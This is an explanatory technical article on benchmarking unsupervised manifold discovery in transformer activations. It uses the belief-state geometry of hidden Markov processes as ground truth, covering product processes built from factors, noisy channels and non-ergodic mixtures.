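# Testing unsupervised manifold discovery on product, mixture and superposed hidden Markov processes

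## Belief states as an answer key for manifold discovery

Manifold discovery is the search for geometric shapes in the internal activity of a neural network. A network that reads text turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. Over many inputs, the points may gather on a curve, a disc or a triangle, and a point's position on the shape then corresponds to some fact about the input. Strictly, a manifold is a smooth shape, but researchers who study the insides of networks also use the word for filled triangles and fractals. The search is unsupervised when the method uses only the activations, without labels for what the points represent.

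Nobody can check the results of manifold discovery in a large language model, because nobody has the true list of shapes. If a method returns twenty triangles, some of them may be artefacts of the method. Small networks trained on data from a known hidden Markov model avoid this problem, because researchers can calculate, point by point, the shape that a good predictor should form and compare it with what the method returns.

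### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a generator with a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token (a symbol from a fixed vocabulary) and either moves to another state or stays in the same one. A starting distribution over the states and one matrix per token describe it completely. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the generator, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$.

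An observer who sees only the tokens cannot see the state. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each state, given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state, written as a row vector $\eta$. When token $x$ arrives, the observer multiplies the belief by that token's matrix and rescales the result so that its entries sum to one:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

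Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. This sum is the probability the observer gave to token $x$ before seeing it. If the generator has been running for a long time, the right belief before any token arrives is the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of steps the generator spends in each state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, introduce the update with a process called Zero-One-Random. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. Its three states are $S_0$ (about to emit 0), $S_1$ (about to emit 1) and $S_R$ (about to emit the random bit), and its matrices, with the states in that order, are

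$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The generator spends a third of its time in each state, so the observer's belief starts at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. If the first token is a 1, multiplying by $T^{(1)}$ gives $(\tfrac16,0,\tfrac13)$. Dividing by the sum of the entries, $\tfrac12$, gives $(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac23)$. The 1 came either from $S_1$, which leaves the generator at $S_R$, or from the random bit, which leaves it at $S_0$, and the first explanation is twice as likely. If a 0 follows, multiplying by $T^{(0)}$ gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$, which rescales to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. After one more token, whether 0 or 1, the observer always knows the state.

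Working through every possible context in this way produces seven beliefs and no others:

| Shortest context | Belief over $(S_0, S_1, S_R)$ | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 |

A belief over three states consists of three probabilities that sum to 1. Any two determine the third, so each belief is a point in a flat triangle, called the simplex. Each corner of the triangle is a belief that gives one state probability 1. The belief geometry of a process is the arrangement of all the beliefs that contexts can produce. For Zero-One-Random, it consists of the three corners and four other points.

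The empty context, the context 10 and the context 01 have the same next-token forecast in the table but different beliefs. The observer knows the state after 01 and will know it one token later after 10. With the empty context, the observer does not know the state and still will not after one more token. A predictor that merged the three would forecast the next token equally well but later tokens worse. The belief geometry is therefore a stronger prediction about a network than a list of its correct outputs.

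### Mess3 and its fractal

Seven points make a thin test, since many arrangements of activations could resemble them by accident. The usual test process is Mess3, which has three hidden states, three tokens and two parameters, $\alpha$ and $x$. With $\beta=(1-\alpha)/2$ and $y=1-2x$, the matrix for each token $z$ is a product of two simpler ones, $T^{(z)}=M\,D^{(z)}$, where

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}y&x&x\\x&y&x\\x&x&y\end{pmatrix},\qquad D^{(a)}=\mathrm{diag}(\alpha,\beta,\beta),\quad D^{(b)}=\mathrm{diag}(\beta,\alpha,\beta),\quad D^{(c)}=\mathrm{diag}(\beta,\beta,\alpha).$$

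Here "diag" means a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each entry of $T^{(z)}$ is therefore a product of two probabilities, one from $M$ and one from $D^{(z)}$. The generator stays in its state with probability $y$ or moves to each of the others with probability $x$. It then emits a token from its current state, choosing that state's favourite token with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two with probability $\beta$. According to *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), a high $\alpha$ makes each token a clearer clue to the state, and a low $x$ makes the states persist.

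A common choice is $\alpha=0.85$ and $x=0.05$. From the uniform starting belief, the token $a$ moves the observer to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second $a$ strengthens the belief in the first state to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a $b$ instead gives about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Every matrix entry is positive, so some doubt always remains and the belief never reaches a corner of the triangle. The update for each token maps the triangle onto a smaller triangle inside it. A long context applies these three maps one after another, so smaller copies of the pattern appear within larger ones. The result is a fractal with infinitely many points, which a network is unlikely to reproduce by accident.

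A generalized HMM keeps the token matrices and update rule of an HMM, but its hidden vector need not be a list of probabilities, as long as every token sequence still has a valid probability. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) use this freedom to build the Bloch Walk process, which emits four tokens and cannot be generated by any finite HMM. Its belief states lie in a disc, whereas those of Mess3 lie in a triangle.

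Infinitely many HMMs can generate the same sequences, and a network has access only to the sequences, so the prediction concerns the smallest generator of the process. Riechers and colleagues note that even this generator's geometry is fixed only up to a linear transformation. A method that returns the Mess3 fractal in a stretched or rotated triangle is therefore correct.

### Finding the fractal in a transformer

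The current line of work starts from a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. The network had four layers and read up to ten tokens at a time. At each token position, it carried a 64-entry vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer added its output. The training data contained only tokens, with no information about hidden states or beliefs.

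After training, the team recorded the residual stream for every possible input and computed the correct belief state for each one with the update rule. They then looked for a single linear map, the same for all inputs, that turned activations into beliefs:

$$b \approx W a + c$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $b$ is the belief, and linear regression finds the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that minimize the squared error. The map identified a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional activation space. Projected onto that plane, the activations formed the Mess3 fractal in close detail.

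A map with this many adjustable numbers might produce a fractal from almost anything, so the team ran several controls:

- They repeated the analysis at successive points in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error of the fit fell along with the network's prediction error.
- They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and examined the other 80%. The fractal was still there, with a similar error.
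- They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target fractal intact but broke the link with context. The best map then sent every activation to roughly the centre of the triangle.

The shuffling control is the most informative of these because it shows that the regression doesn't impose the shape. Riechers and colleagues later tested a wrong answer key. They built an approximate model of each process that uses only the last three tokens, and tried to map the activations onto that model's beliefs. They then compared the similarities between pairs of beliefs with those in the mapped activations. The agreement score ($R^2$, explained below) was at least 0.99 for the true geometry, but never exceeded 0.88 for the approximate models and stayed below 0.6 for the approximate model of Bloch Walk. The true geometry also appeared in several kinds of recurrent network, which process tokens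 one at a time and work quite differently from transformers.

Whether activations match the belief-state key can depend on where in the network one looks. Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, a bit that is 1 when the two differ. This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which share a next-token forecast. No single layer held the full belief geometry, but the activations of all layers joined end to end did. Piotrowski and colleagues examined one-layer transformers partway through the layer, after the attention step that gathers information from earlier tokens, and found a fractal that differed from the belief geometry. Attention adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token, whereas the full belief update depends on the tokens jointly. The second half of the layer transforms this fractal into the belief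 geometry. A discovery method applied at the midpoint could therefore find a real structure and still score badly against the key.

There is also no guarantee that a linear map exists. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or task without representing the beliefs linearly. Trained networks have been observed to represent them linearly, but this should be confirmed for each network before it is used to grade a method. Shai and colleagues show that the beliefs are present in the network, but do not claim that it carries out the belief update internally.

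### Measuring shapes in activations

Later experiments rely on three tools, and each answers a different question.

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes how a cloud of points spreads out. It centres the cloud, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction, the cumulative explained variance of the first $k$ directions is

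$$\mathrm{CEV}(k)=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots}$$

with the sum in the denominator running over all directions. Researchers often quote the number of directions needed to reach 95% and treat it as the effective dimension of the cloud. It is a rough count. In one Mess3 network of Piotrowski and colleagues, with $\alpha=0.6$ and $x=0.15$, the first two directions of the final residual stream explained 77% of the variance and the first three explained 98%, although the belief geometry itself is flat and needs only two.

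Linear regression onto belief states tests whether the beliefs can be read off the activations. The usual score is $R^2$, which equals one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the total squared spread of the true beliefs around their average. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always returns the average belief scores 0. The score should be computed on contexts held out from the fit and compared with a baseline. Ray, Riechers and Shai report a held-out $R^2$ of about 0.985 for a transformer trained on data from two Mess3 sources, against about 0.45 for an untrained network. An $R^2$ of 0.5 would therefore mean very little here. The untrained network scores well above zero because even random weights pass on some information about recent tokens, and beliefs depend heavily on those tokens.

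A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to break activations into parts. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

The directions $d_k$ are the same for every input, and there are usually many more of them than the activation space has dimensions. The weights $f_k$, called latents, change with the input, and training pushes most of them to zero. Simplex, the research group Shai and Riechers belong to, explains that this design assumes networks represent a great many separate features, each present in few inputs, in fewer dimensions than there are features. A belief triangle doesn't fit this assumption well, because its points vary continuously over a plane and the network uses that plane on every input.

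### Supervised probes and blind recovery

The regression used on Mess3 is a supervised probe. The researcher supplies the correct belief state for each activation in the fitting data, and the regression searches for directions that reproduce it. This works well for establishing that a network holds a known geometry, but it cannot discover an unknown one. It can also succeed when the geometry accounts for only a small part of the activity, because it ignores every direction that does not help predict the belief state. Nobody can compute the belief states behind ordinary text, so this kind of probe has no direct counterpart for language models.

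Blind recovery means finding the shapes from activations alone, without belief states, labels or the number of shapes. The belief states are used only afterwards, to score the result. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure of this type that starts from clusters of SAE latents and takes the part of each activation that a given cluster contributes. It then fits these partial activations with AANet, a network that expresses every point as a blend of a few extreme points, and repeats the fit with two to seven extreme points. A bend in the curve of fitting error against the number of extreme points suggests how many corners the shape has. The procedure excludes shapes with two corners, because a line segment looks the same as an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

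For a single process, much simpler methods are enough. Piotrowski and colleagues applied PCA to the final activations of their Mess3 networks, and the fractal appeared in the leading directions. Simplex rightly calls this an unsupervised analysis, though the team used the true beliefs to colour the points and sometimes rotated the axes slightly to match the theory. PCA works here because nearly all the variation in the activations belongs to one low-dimensional object. Finding the few directions along which the activations spread is therefore enough to find the shape, without having to work out which directions belong together.

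That decision becomes unavoidable when several processes run at once, or when each sequence comes from one of several sources, because PCA ranks directions by variance but does not sort them into groups. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes running side by side. Regression onto each process's belief states recovered all five geometries. They concluded that finding the corresponding subspaces without supervision will require new tools.

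## Building a process from parts that run at the same time

A product process consists of several smaller processes, called factors, that run at the same time. At each step, every factor emits its own symbol, called a sub-token. The network receives only a single token, an integer that represents the combination of sub-tokens.

If two factors each emit 0 or 1, their combinations give four tokens: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. A network receives these as four unrelated symbols, with no sign that B and D share a sub-token, so it can learn about the two factors only from the statistics of whole sequences.

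### The tensor product and the belief update

The hidden state of the whole process is a combination of factor states. Two factors with $d_1$ and $d_2$ states have $d_1 d_2$ combinations. If the factors run independently, the probability that both make particular moves and emit particular sub-tokens is the product of the two separate probabilities. The tensor product $\otimes$, which for matrices also goes by the name Kronecker product, collects all these products in one larger matrix. For a token $x$ that stands for the sub-tokens $z_1$ and $z_2$,

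$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(z_1)} \otimes T_2^{(z_2)}.$$

With more factors, the product has more terms. The same operation combines beliefs:

$$(a,\,1-a)\otimes(b,\,1-b) = \big(ab,\; a(1-b),\; (1-a)b,\; (1-a)(1-b)\big).$$

A joint belief of this form is a product state. An observer who holds this belief would learn nothing about one factor by learning the state of the other.

Beliefs that start as a product stay a product. The proof needs two rules. Tensor products multiply part by part, so $(\eta_1\otimes\eta_2)(T_1\otimes T_2)=\eta_1T_1\otimes\eta_2T_2$, and the entries of a tensor product add up to the product of the separate sums. Putting both into the belief update gives

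$$\eta'=\frac{(\eta_1\otimes\eta_2)(T_1\otimes T_2)}{(\eta_1\otimes\eta_2)(T_1\otimes T_2)\mathbf 1}=\frac{\eta_1T_1}{\eta_1T_1\mathbf 1_1}\otimes\frac{\eta_2T_2}{\eta_2T_2\mathbf 1_2}=\eta_1'\otimes\eta_2'.$$

Each part on the right is the ordinary update of one factor with its own sub-token. We can therefore compute the true geometry of a product process by running one small update per factor, without building the large matrix. Independent factors that start from their stationary distributions meet the starting condition.

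There are two natural ways to store such beliefs. The joint representation keeps a probability for every combination of states. The factored representation keeps a separate belief for each factor, in subspaces at right angles to one another. For $N$ factors with hidden spaces of dimension $d_1,\dots,d_N$, they need

$$D_{\text{joint}}=\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\text{fact}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}(d_n-1)$$

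dimensions. Each "minus one" is there because a belief must add up to one. The joint count multiplies with every new factor, while the factored count only adds.

### Two factors and four tokens

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues work through the smallest interesting case, with two factors of the same simple type. Each factor has two states, here $u$ and $v$. In $u$ it always emits 1, and it moves to $v$ with probability $p$. In $v$ it emits 0 and returns to $u$ with probability $q$; otherwise it emits 1 and stays. With the states in the order $u$, $v$,

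$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\q&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1-p&p\\0&1-q\end{pmatrix}.$$

After a 0 the observer is certain that the factor is in $u$. With every 1 that follows, $v$ becomes more likely.

Suppose that $p=q=\tfrac12$ for factor 1 and $p=q=\tfrac13$ for factor 2. After a 0 and then $n$ ones, the observer gives state $u$ the probability $1/(n+1)$ for factor 1 and $2/(n+2)$ for factor 2. Before any token arrives, both probabilities are $\tfrac12$. A few contexts then give these beliefs:

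| Context | Factor 1 in $u$ | Factor 2 in $u$ | Joint belief over $(uu, uv, vu, vv)$ | Point in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) |
| A | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| D | 1/3 | 2/5 | (2/15, 3/15, 4/15, 6/15) | (−1/6, −1/10) |
| DB | 1 | 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) | (1/2, −1/6) |
| DBC | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |

The large matrix gives the same answer as the two small ones. For token D it is

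$$T^{(D)}=T_1^{(1)}\otimes T_2^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&\tfrac16&\tfrac13&\tfrac16\\0&\tfrac13&0&\tfrac13\\0&0&\tfrac13&\tfrac16\\0&0&0&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the starting belief by it gives $(2,3,4,6)/24$. The entries sum to $\tfrac58$, which is the probability of seeing D first, and dividing the vector by this sum gives the belief in the table.

The joint beliefs are points in a tetrahedron, which is the simplex for four outcomes, with one corner for each pair of states. They do not fill it. A joint belief $(j_{uu},j_{uv},j_{vu},j_{vv})$ is a product exactly when

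$$j_{uu}\,j_{vv}=j_{uv}\,j_{vu},$$

and this equation describes a saddle-shaped surface. For the context D, both sides equal $12/225$. The surface contains all four corners of the tetrahedron and four of its six edges. It misses the edge from $uu$ to $vv$, whose midpoint $(\tfrac12,0,0,\tfrac12)$ is the belief of an observer who is sure that the factors are in the same state but has no idea which.

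The factored representation needs only one number per factor. Shai and colleagues use the probability of the first state minus one half, so every belief becomes a point in a square with sides of length one. The map from the tetrahedron to this square is linear, since the probability that factor 1 is in $u$ is $j_{uu}+j_{uv}$, and for factor 2 it is $j_{uu}+j_{vu}$. The map loses no information about beliefs on the surface, because multiplying the two factor beliefs together restores the joint one. Away from the surface, many joint beliefs map to the same point of the square.

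The surface is two-dimensional but curved, so no plane contains it. PCA would need three directions for the joint representation and two for the square. Each factor's beliefs are sums of joint beliefs, so a linear regression can recover them equally well from either representation. A good fit therefore doesn't show which representation a network uses, so the test has to rely on the number of dimensions and the angles between subspaces.

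### Five factors and 432 tokens

For their experiments, Shai and colleagues use five factors, each with a three-dimensional hidden space. Three are Mess3 processes with $\alpha=0.6$ and $x=0.15$, which emit sub-tokens 0 to 2. Two are Bloch Walk processes with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=3$, which emit sub-tokens 0 to 3. (These letters have separate meanings in the two processes.) The token is the integer

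$$x=z_1+3z_2+9z_3+27z_4+108z_5,$$

which runs from 0 to 431. The vocabulary has 433 entries, because the transformers also receive a special marker at the start of each sequence.

The Mess3 matrices are the same as in the previous section, except that each sub-token gives weaker evidence about the hidden state. The belief in the matching state is 0.6 after one sub-token and about 0.73 after a second identical one.

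Bloch Walk needs the generalized form of the update. Its hidden vector is $(1,b_x,b_z)$, where $(b_x,b_z)$ is a point in a disc of radius 1. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=3$, the matrices come out as

$$T^{(0)},T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0&\pm0.15\\0&-0.2&0\\\pm0.15&0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(2)},T^{(3)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&\pm0.15&0\\\pm0.15&0.25&0\\0&0&-0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

with the plus sign for sub-tokens 0 and 2 and the minus sign for 1 and 3. The entry $-0.2$ cannot be a probability, so this is not an HMM. The rescaling step also changes slightly: the observer divides by the first entry of the new vector, where an HMM would need the sum of all entries. This first entry is the probability of the sub-token, for example $0.25+0.15\,b_z$ for sub-token 0. Riechers and colleagues derived the process from repeated measurements on a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, and $b_x$ and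 $b_z$ are two of the coordinates that physicists use for its state.

From the centre of the disc, each of the four sub-tokens moves the belief 0.6 of the way to the edge. Sub-token 0 moves it up the $z$ axis, 1 moves it down, and 2 and 3 move it in opposite directions along the $x$ axis. The effect of a later sub-token depends on the earlier ones. For example, a 2 after a 0 moves the belief from $(x, z) = (0, 0.6)$ to $(0.6, -0.48)$, which changes the sign of the $z$ coordinate.

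Each token updates all five beliefs at once. If a sequence opens with token 308, the sub-tokens are 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2, since $2+0+9+81+216=308$. The ground-truth beliefs then become $(0.2,0.2,0.6)$, $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.6,0.2)$ for the three Mess3 processes, and $(-0.6,0)$ and $(0.6,0)$ for the two Bloch Walks.

Each factor emits all its sub-tokens equally often, so each of the 432 tokens has probability 1/432 at every position. A network can therefore find the factors only from how tokens follow one another, not from how often each token appears.

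The joint space has $3^5=243$ dimensions, and beliefs vary in 242 of them. The factored representation needs only ten, two for each factor. The contrast is smaller under PCA, where the true joint beliefs need about 135 directions to reach 95% of the variance, according to Shai and colleagues. Many of the other joint directions carry little variance because they describe products of small deviations in several factors. The gap between 135 and ten is still wide enough for a clear test, and trained transformers end up close to ten.

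This process is easier than it may look because, unlike in Zero-One-Random, each factor's belief corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of its next sub-token. A network that only tracked next-token probabilities would therefore have all the information in the beliefs. Shai and colleagues make clear that the experiment tests whether a network arranges this information in joint or factored form.

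### Factors that influence one another

Real processes rarely run in complete isolation. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, give the example of a solar-powered Mars rover, where the weather and the motor both affect the battery. To include such cases, Shai and colleagues make a dependency chain, in which the dynamics of each factor depend on sub-tokens that earlier factors emit at the same step:

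$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(z_1)}\otimes T_2^{(z_2\mid z_1)}\otimes T_3^{(z_3\mid z_1,z_2)}\otimes\cdots$$

The matrix of factor 2 now depends on $z_1$, but the operator is still a tensor product, which is all the proof above requires. This works because an observer can decode both $z_1$ and $z_2$ from the token, and so always knows which matrix to apply. Boyd and colleagues prove that the operator has this product form for every network of parts whose dependencies contain no loops.

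In the small example, suppose factor 2 uses $p=q=\tfrac12$ whenever factor 1 emits 0, and $p=q=\tfrac13$ whenever factor 1 emits 1. Factor 2 emits a 1 in both B and D. The observer gives state $u$ of factor 2 probability $\tfrac13$ if B comes first and $\tfrac25$ if D comes first. With independent factors, the probability would be $\tfrac25$ in both cases. A scatter plot of the points in the square would therefore show correlation between the two coordinates, which matters for any method that looks for statistically independent parts. Within each context, the belief is still a product, and a point in the square still contains everything the observer needs.

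When the ratio $p/q$ of factor 2 depends on factor 1's output, the stationary distribution of the pair is correlated, so a sequence that uses it as the starting belief begins outside the surface. Shai and colleagues suggest starting from a product distribution instead, and note that updates of this form generally bring beliefs outside the surface back towards it.

Their own five-factor chain avoids the problem, since every version of Mess3 has the same uniform stationary distribution and every version of Bloch Walk starts from the centre of the disc. Although the general formula allows a factor to depend on all the earlier ones, the listed configuration selects each factor's parameters by the sub-token of the factor just before it:

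| Factor | Preceding sub-token 0 | Preceding sub-token 1 | Preceding sub-token 2 | Preceding sub-token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mess3) | $\alpha=0.60$, $x=0.15$ at all times | – | – | – |
| 2 and 3 (Mess3) | $\alpha=0.60$, $x=0.15$ | $\alpha=0.79$, $x=0.11$ | $\alpha=0.60$, $x=0.50$ | – |
| 4 (Bloch Walk) | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=2.5$ | $\beta=3$ | – |
| 5 (Bloch Walk) | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=2.5$ | $\beta=3$ | $\beta=3.5$ |

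A Mess3 factor with $x=0.50$ leaves its current state at every step, while one with $x=0.11$ stays 78% of the time. A larger $\beta$ makes each Bloch Walk sub-token less informative.

Influence can also run in both directions. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) study agents whose outputs serve as each other's inputs, and prove that the operator is again a tensor product. For two agents, the only change is that the belief about one of them must also cover the action it has just chosen, which the other will receive at the next step. They also build a "telephone" process, in which $N$ agents pass messages around a ring. With three memory states and three actions per agent, the joint count is $9^N-1$ and the factored count is $8N$, or 728 against 24 for three agents. As with the five-factor process, the contrast is smaller when measured by variance. For three to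 five agents, capturing 95% of the variance takes 2.5 to 11 times as many directions for the joint beliefs as for the factored ones.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two output streams can be described as a feedback loop between two agents. Because such a decomposition always exists, it is useful only when its parts are small. They add that a process may have several factored descriptions, and that nobody yet knows which one a transformer would tend to use. This complicates tests of blind recovery, because a method might return a valid decomposition that differs from the planted one.

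### Why every combination needs its own token

All of these results assume that the observer can recover every sub-token from the token. Suppose that someone simplifies the two-factor process by merging B and C into one token, which then means "exactly one of the factors emitted 0". The operator for the merged token is a sum:

$$T^{(B\text{ or }C)}=T_1^{(0)}\otimes T_2^{(1)}+T_1^{(1)}\otimes T_2^{(0)}.$$

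A sum of tensor products is generally not a tensor product. If the merged token comes first, the joint belief over $(uu,uv,vu,vv)$ becomes $(\tfrac38,\tfrac38,\tfrac28,0)$. The observer now knows that at least one factor is in $u$. A separate belief about each factor cannot express this dependence, because learning that one factor is in $v$ would tell the observer that the other is in $u$.

Ehrlich and colleagues show that, in a larger process, hiding one agent's actions makes the data simpler to look at but harder to predict. With all actions visible, eight dimensions are enough for the factored beliefs. With either agent's actions hidden, the observer has to track an entangled joint belief of about 22 dimensions.

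### A noisy channel and the loss it causes

A noisy channel breaks the factored form by a controlled amount. Shai and colleagues take the five independent factors and, with probability $\varepsilon$, replace each token with a random one before the network sees it. If $T^{(x)}$ is the operator without noise, the operator with noise is

$$T_\varepsilon^{(x)}=(1-\varepsilon)\,T^{(x)}+\frac{\varepsilon}{431}\sum_{x'\neq x}T^{(x')}.$$

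The experiments use eight noise levels: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the main text, the replacement can be any token, but in the appendix it can be any token except the original. With 432 tokens, this difference changes the effective noise level by less than 0.25% of its value.

The noise affects the whole token, so all five sub-tokens are genuine together or false together. The observer does not know which is the case, and this shared doubt is what links the factors. In the two-factor example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, suppose that the first token is A. Without noise, both factors would certainly be in $u$. With noise, the joint belief is

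$$\eta=\tfrac1{35}\,(17,\,6,\,6,\,6).$$

If the observer now learned that factor 1 was in $v$, the token A would have to be false, and the observer would also lose the evidence about factor 2.

A factored representation can keep only the separate beliefs, which here give $u$ a probability of $\tfrac{23}{35}$ for each factor. Multiplying these beliefs gives $vv$ a probability of about 0.118, but the correct value is $\tfrac6{35}$, or about 0.171. The factors can produce another genuine A only from $vv$, and they do so one time in six, so the correct probability of another genuine A is about 2.9%, while the factored representation gives 2.0%.

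Total correlation measures how much a belief loses in this way. Let $\eta_n$ be the belief about factor $n$ alone, which one obtains by adding up the joint belief over the states of all the other factors. The total correlation is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the joint belief and the product of these separate beliefs:

$$C[\eta]=D\Big[\eta\,\Big\|\,\bigotimes_{n}\eta_n\Big]=\sum_s \eta(s)\,\log\frac{\eta(s)}{\prod_n\eta_n(s_n)}.$$

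The sum runs over all combinations $s$ of hidden states. It is zero when the belief is a product and positive otherwise. With two factors, it equals the mutual information between their states. In the example it is about 0.028 with natural logarithms, or 0.04 bits. This formula applies to HMM factors. Bloch Walk beliefs are not lists of probabilities, so they need the quantum version of relative entropy, which Shai and colleagues say fits the same definition.

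Shai and colleagues show that the product of the separate beliefs is the closest product state in relative entropy. It is generally not the closest in Euclidean distance, so a point's apparent distance from the surface of product states is a poor guide to how much information is lost by replacing the joint belief with that product.

For any context, the loss penalty for forecasting tokens from the factored belief is at most the total correlation of the hidden states, because future tokens depend on the past only through those states. The penalty may be much smaller, so comparing the next-token forecasts directly is a better way to measure what a network would gain by leaving the factored form.

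### Vocabulary size and matching factors

The vocabulary grows as fast as the joint space. Adding one more Mess3 factor to the five-factor process would raise the number of tokens from 432 to 1,296. Ten Mess3 factors alone would need 59,049 tokens, and twenty would need about 3.5 billion. Tokens can't be merged to save space, because that would destroy the factored form the process is meant to have. In its plain form, the construction therefore suits a handful of factors, far fewer than the features researchers expect to find in a language model.

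The choice of factors also limits what the five-factor process can test. All three Mess3 factors in the independent experiment have the same parameters, and so do both Bloch Walk factors. This repetition does no harm when distinguishing joint from factored representations, which was the experiment's purpose, but it is a serious weakness for testing blind recovery, because PCA has no basis for separating the directions of factors that vary equally. Nor can anyone tell from a recovered triangle's shape which of the three Mess3 factors it belongs to. Every factor also occupies a plane, so a method that assumes two-dimensional parts would get the dimension right without having to discover it. A better test would give each factor its own parameters and include factors with more or fewer hidden dimensions. Neither change affects the proof or makes the belief calculation more complicated.

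## Building a mixture whose source is fixed at the start

In a product process, every factor contributes to every token. A non-ergodic mixture also consists of several processes, called components, but each sequence comes entirely from one of them, chosen at random before the first token. The network receives only the tokens, so it has to infer the active component from them.

Ray and colleagues study these mixtures because language models are trained on text with the same structure. A text that opens with "Do not make" could come from an instruction manual or a forum post, and the words that follow gradually reveal which.

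### Ergodic and non-ergodic sources

A source is ergodic if a single, sufficiently long sample shows all the statistics of the source. Mess3 is ergodic because its generator keeps returning to all three states, so all long sequences have similar statistics. A source that picks one of two biased coins at random and flips it for the whole sequence is not ergodic. If one coin lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%, about half of all flips across many sequences are heads, but the share in any one long sequence is close to 70% or 30%.

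A process is stationary if its statistics do not change over time. Ray and colleagues point out that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, and that it is non-ergodic if the mixture has more than one member.

A product can be non-ergodic by accident. For example, the Zero-One-Random process emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in turn. Two copies of it both advance one place in this cycle at every step, so the offset between them never changes. If each copy starts at a random place, their product is a mixture of three equally likely components, one for each offset. Mess3 factors avoid this problem because their states do not follow a fixed cycle.

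### The direct sum and the belief update

The hidden states of a mixture are the hidden states of all its components, placed side by side. For each token, the matrices of the components become blocks along the diagonal of one larger matrix, with zeros everywhere else. This operation is the direct sum, written $\oplus$. For two components,

$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\oplus T_2^{(x)}=\begin{pmatrix}T_1^{(x)}&0\\0&T_2^{(x)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

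The zeros make it impossible for the generator to move from one component to the other. Its starting vector places the components' own starting beliefs end to end, each multiplied by the prior probability of that component:

$$\eta=(w_1\eta_1,\;w_2\eta_2),\qquad w_1+w_2=1.$$

*Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2025) notes that this vector is stationary for any choice of weights, provided each component starts from its own stationary distribution. Unlike the matrices of a single Mess3 process, a mixture's matrices do not determine its stationary starting belief, so whoever builds the mixture must also choose the prior.

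Every later belief has the same form as the starting vector. To see this, let $r_c=\eta_cT_c^{(x)}\mathbf1$ be the probability that component $c$ gives to the token $x$ that has just arrived. The ordinary update for that component alone is $\eta_c'=\eta_cT_c^{(x)}/r_c$, so $\eta_cT_c^{(x)}=r_c\eta_c'$. The update for the whole mixture is then

$$\eta'=\frac{(w_1\eta_1T_1^{(x)},\;w_2\eta_2T_2^{(x)})}{w_1r_1+w_2r_2}=(w_1'\eta_1',\;w_2'\eta_2'),\qquad w_c'=\frac{w_cr_c}{w_1r_1+w_2r_2}.$$

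The belief for each component updates as if that component were the only generator. The new weight $w_c'$ is the posterior probability of component $c$, by Bayes' rule. The components interact only through the denominator, a single number. Adding more components adds blocks to the vector and terms to the denominator, but the argument is the same.

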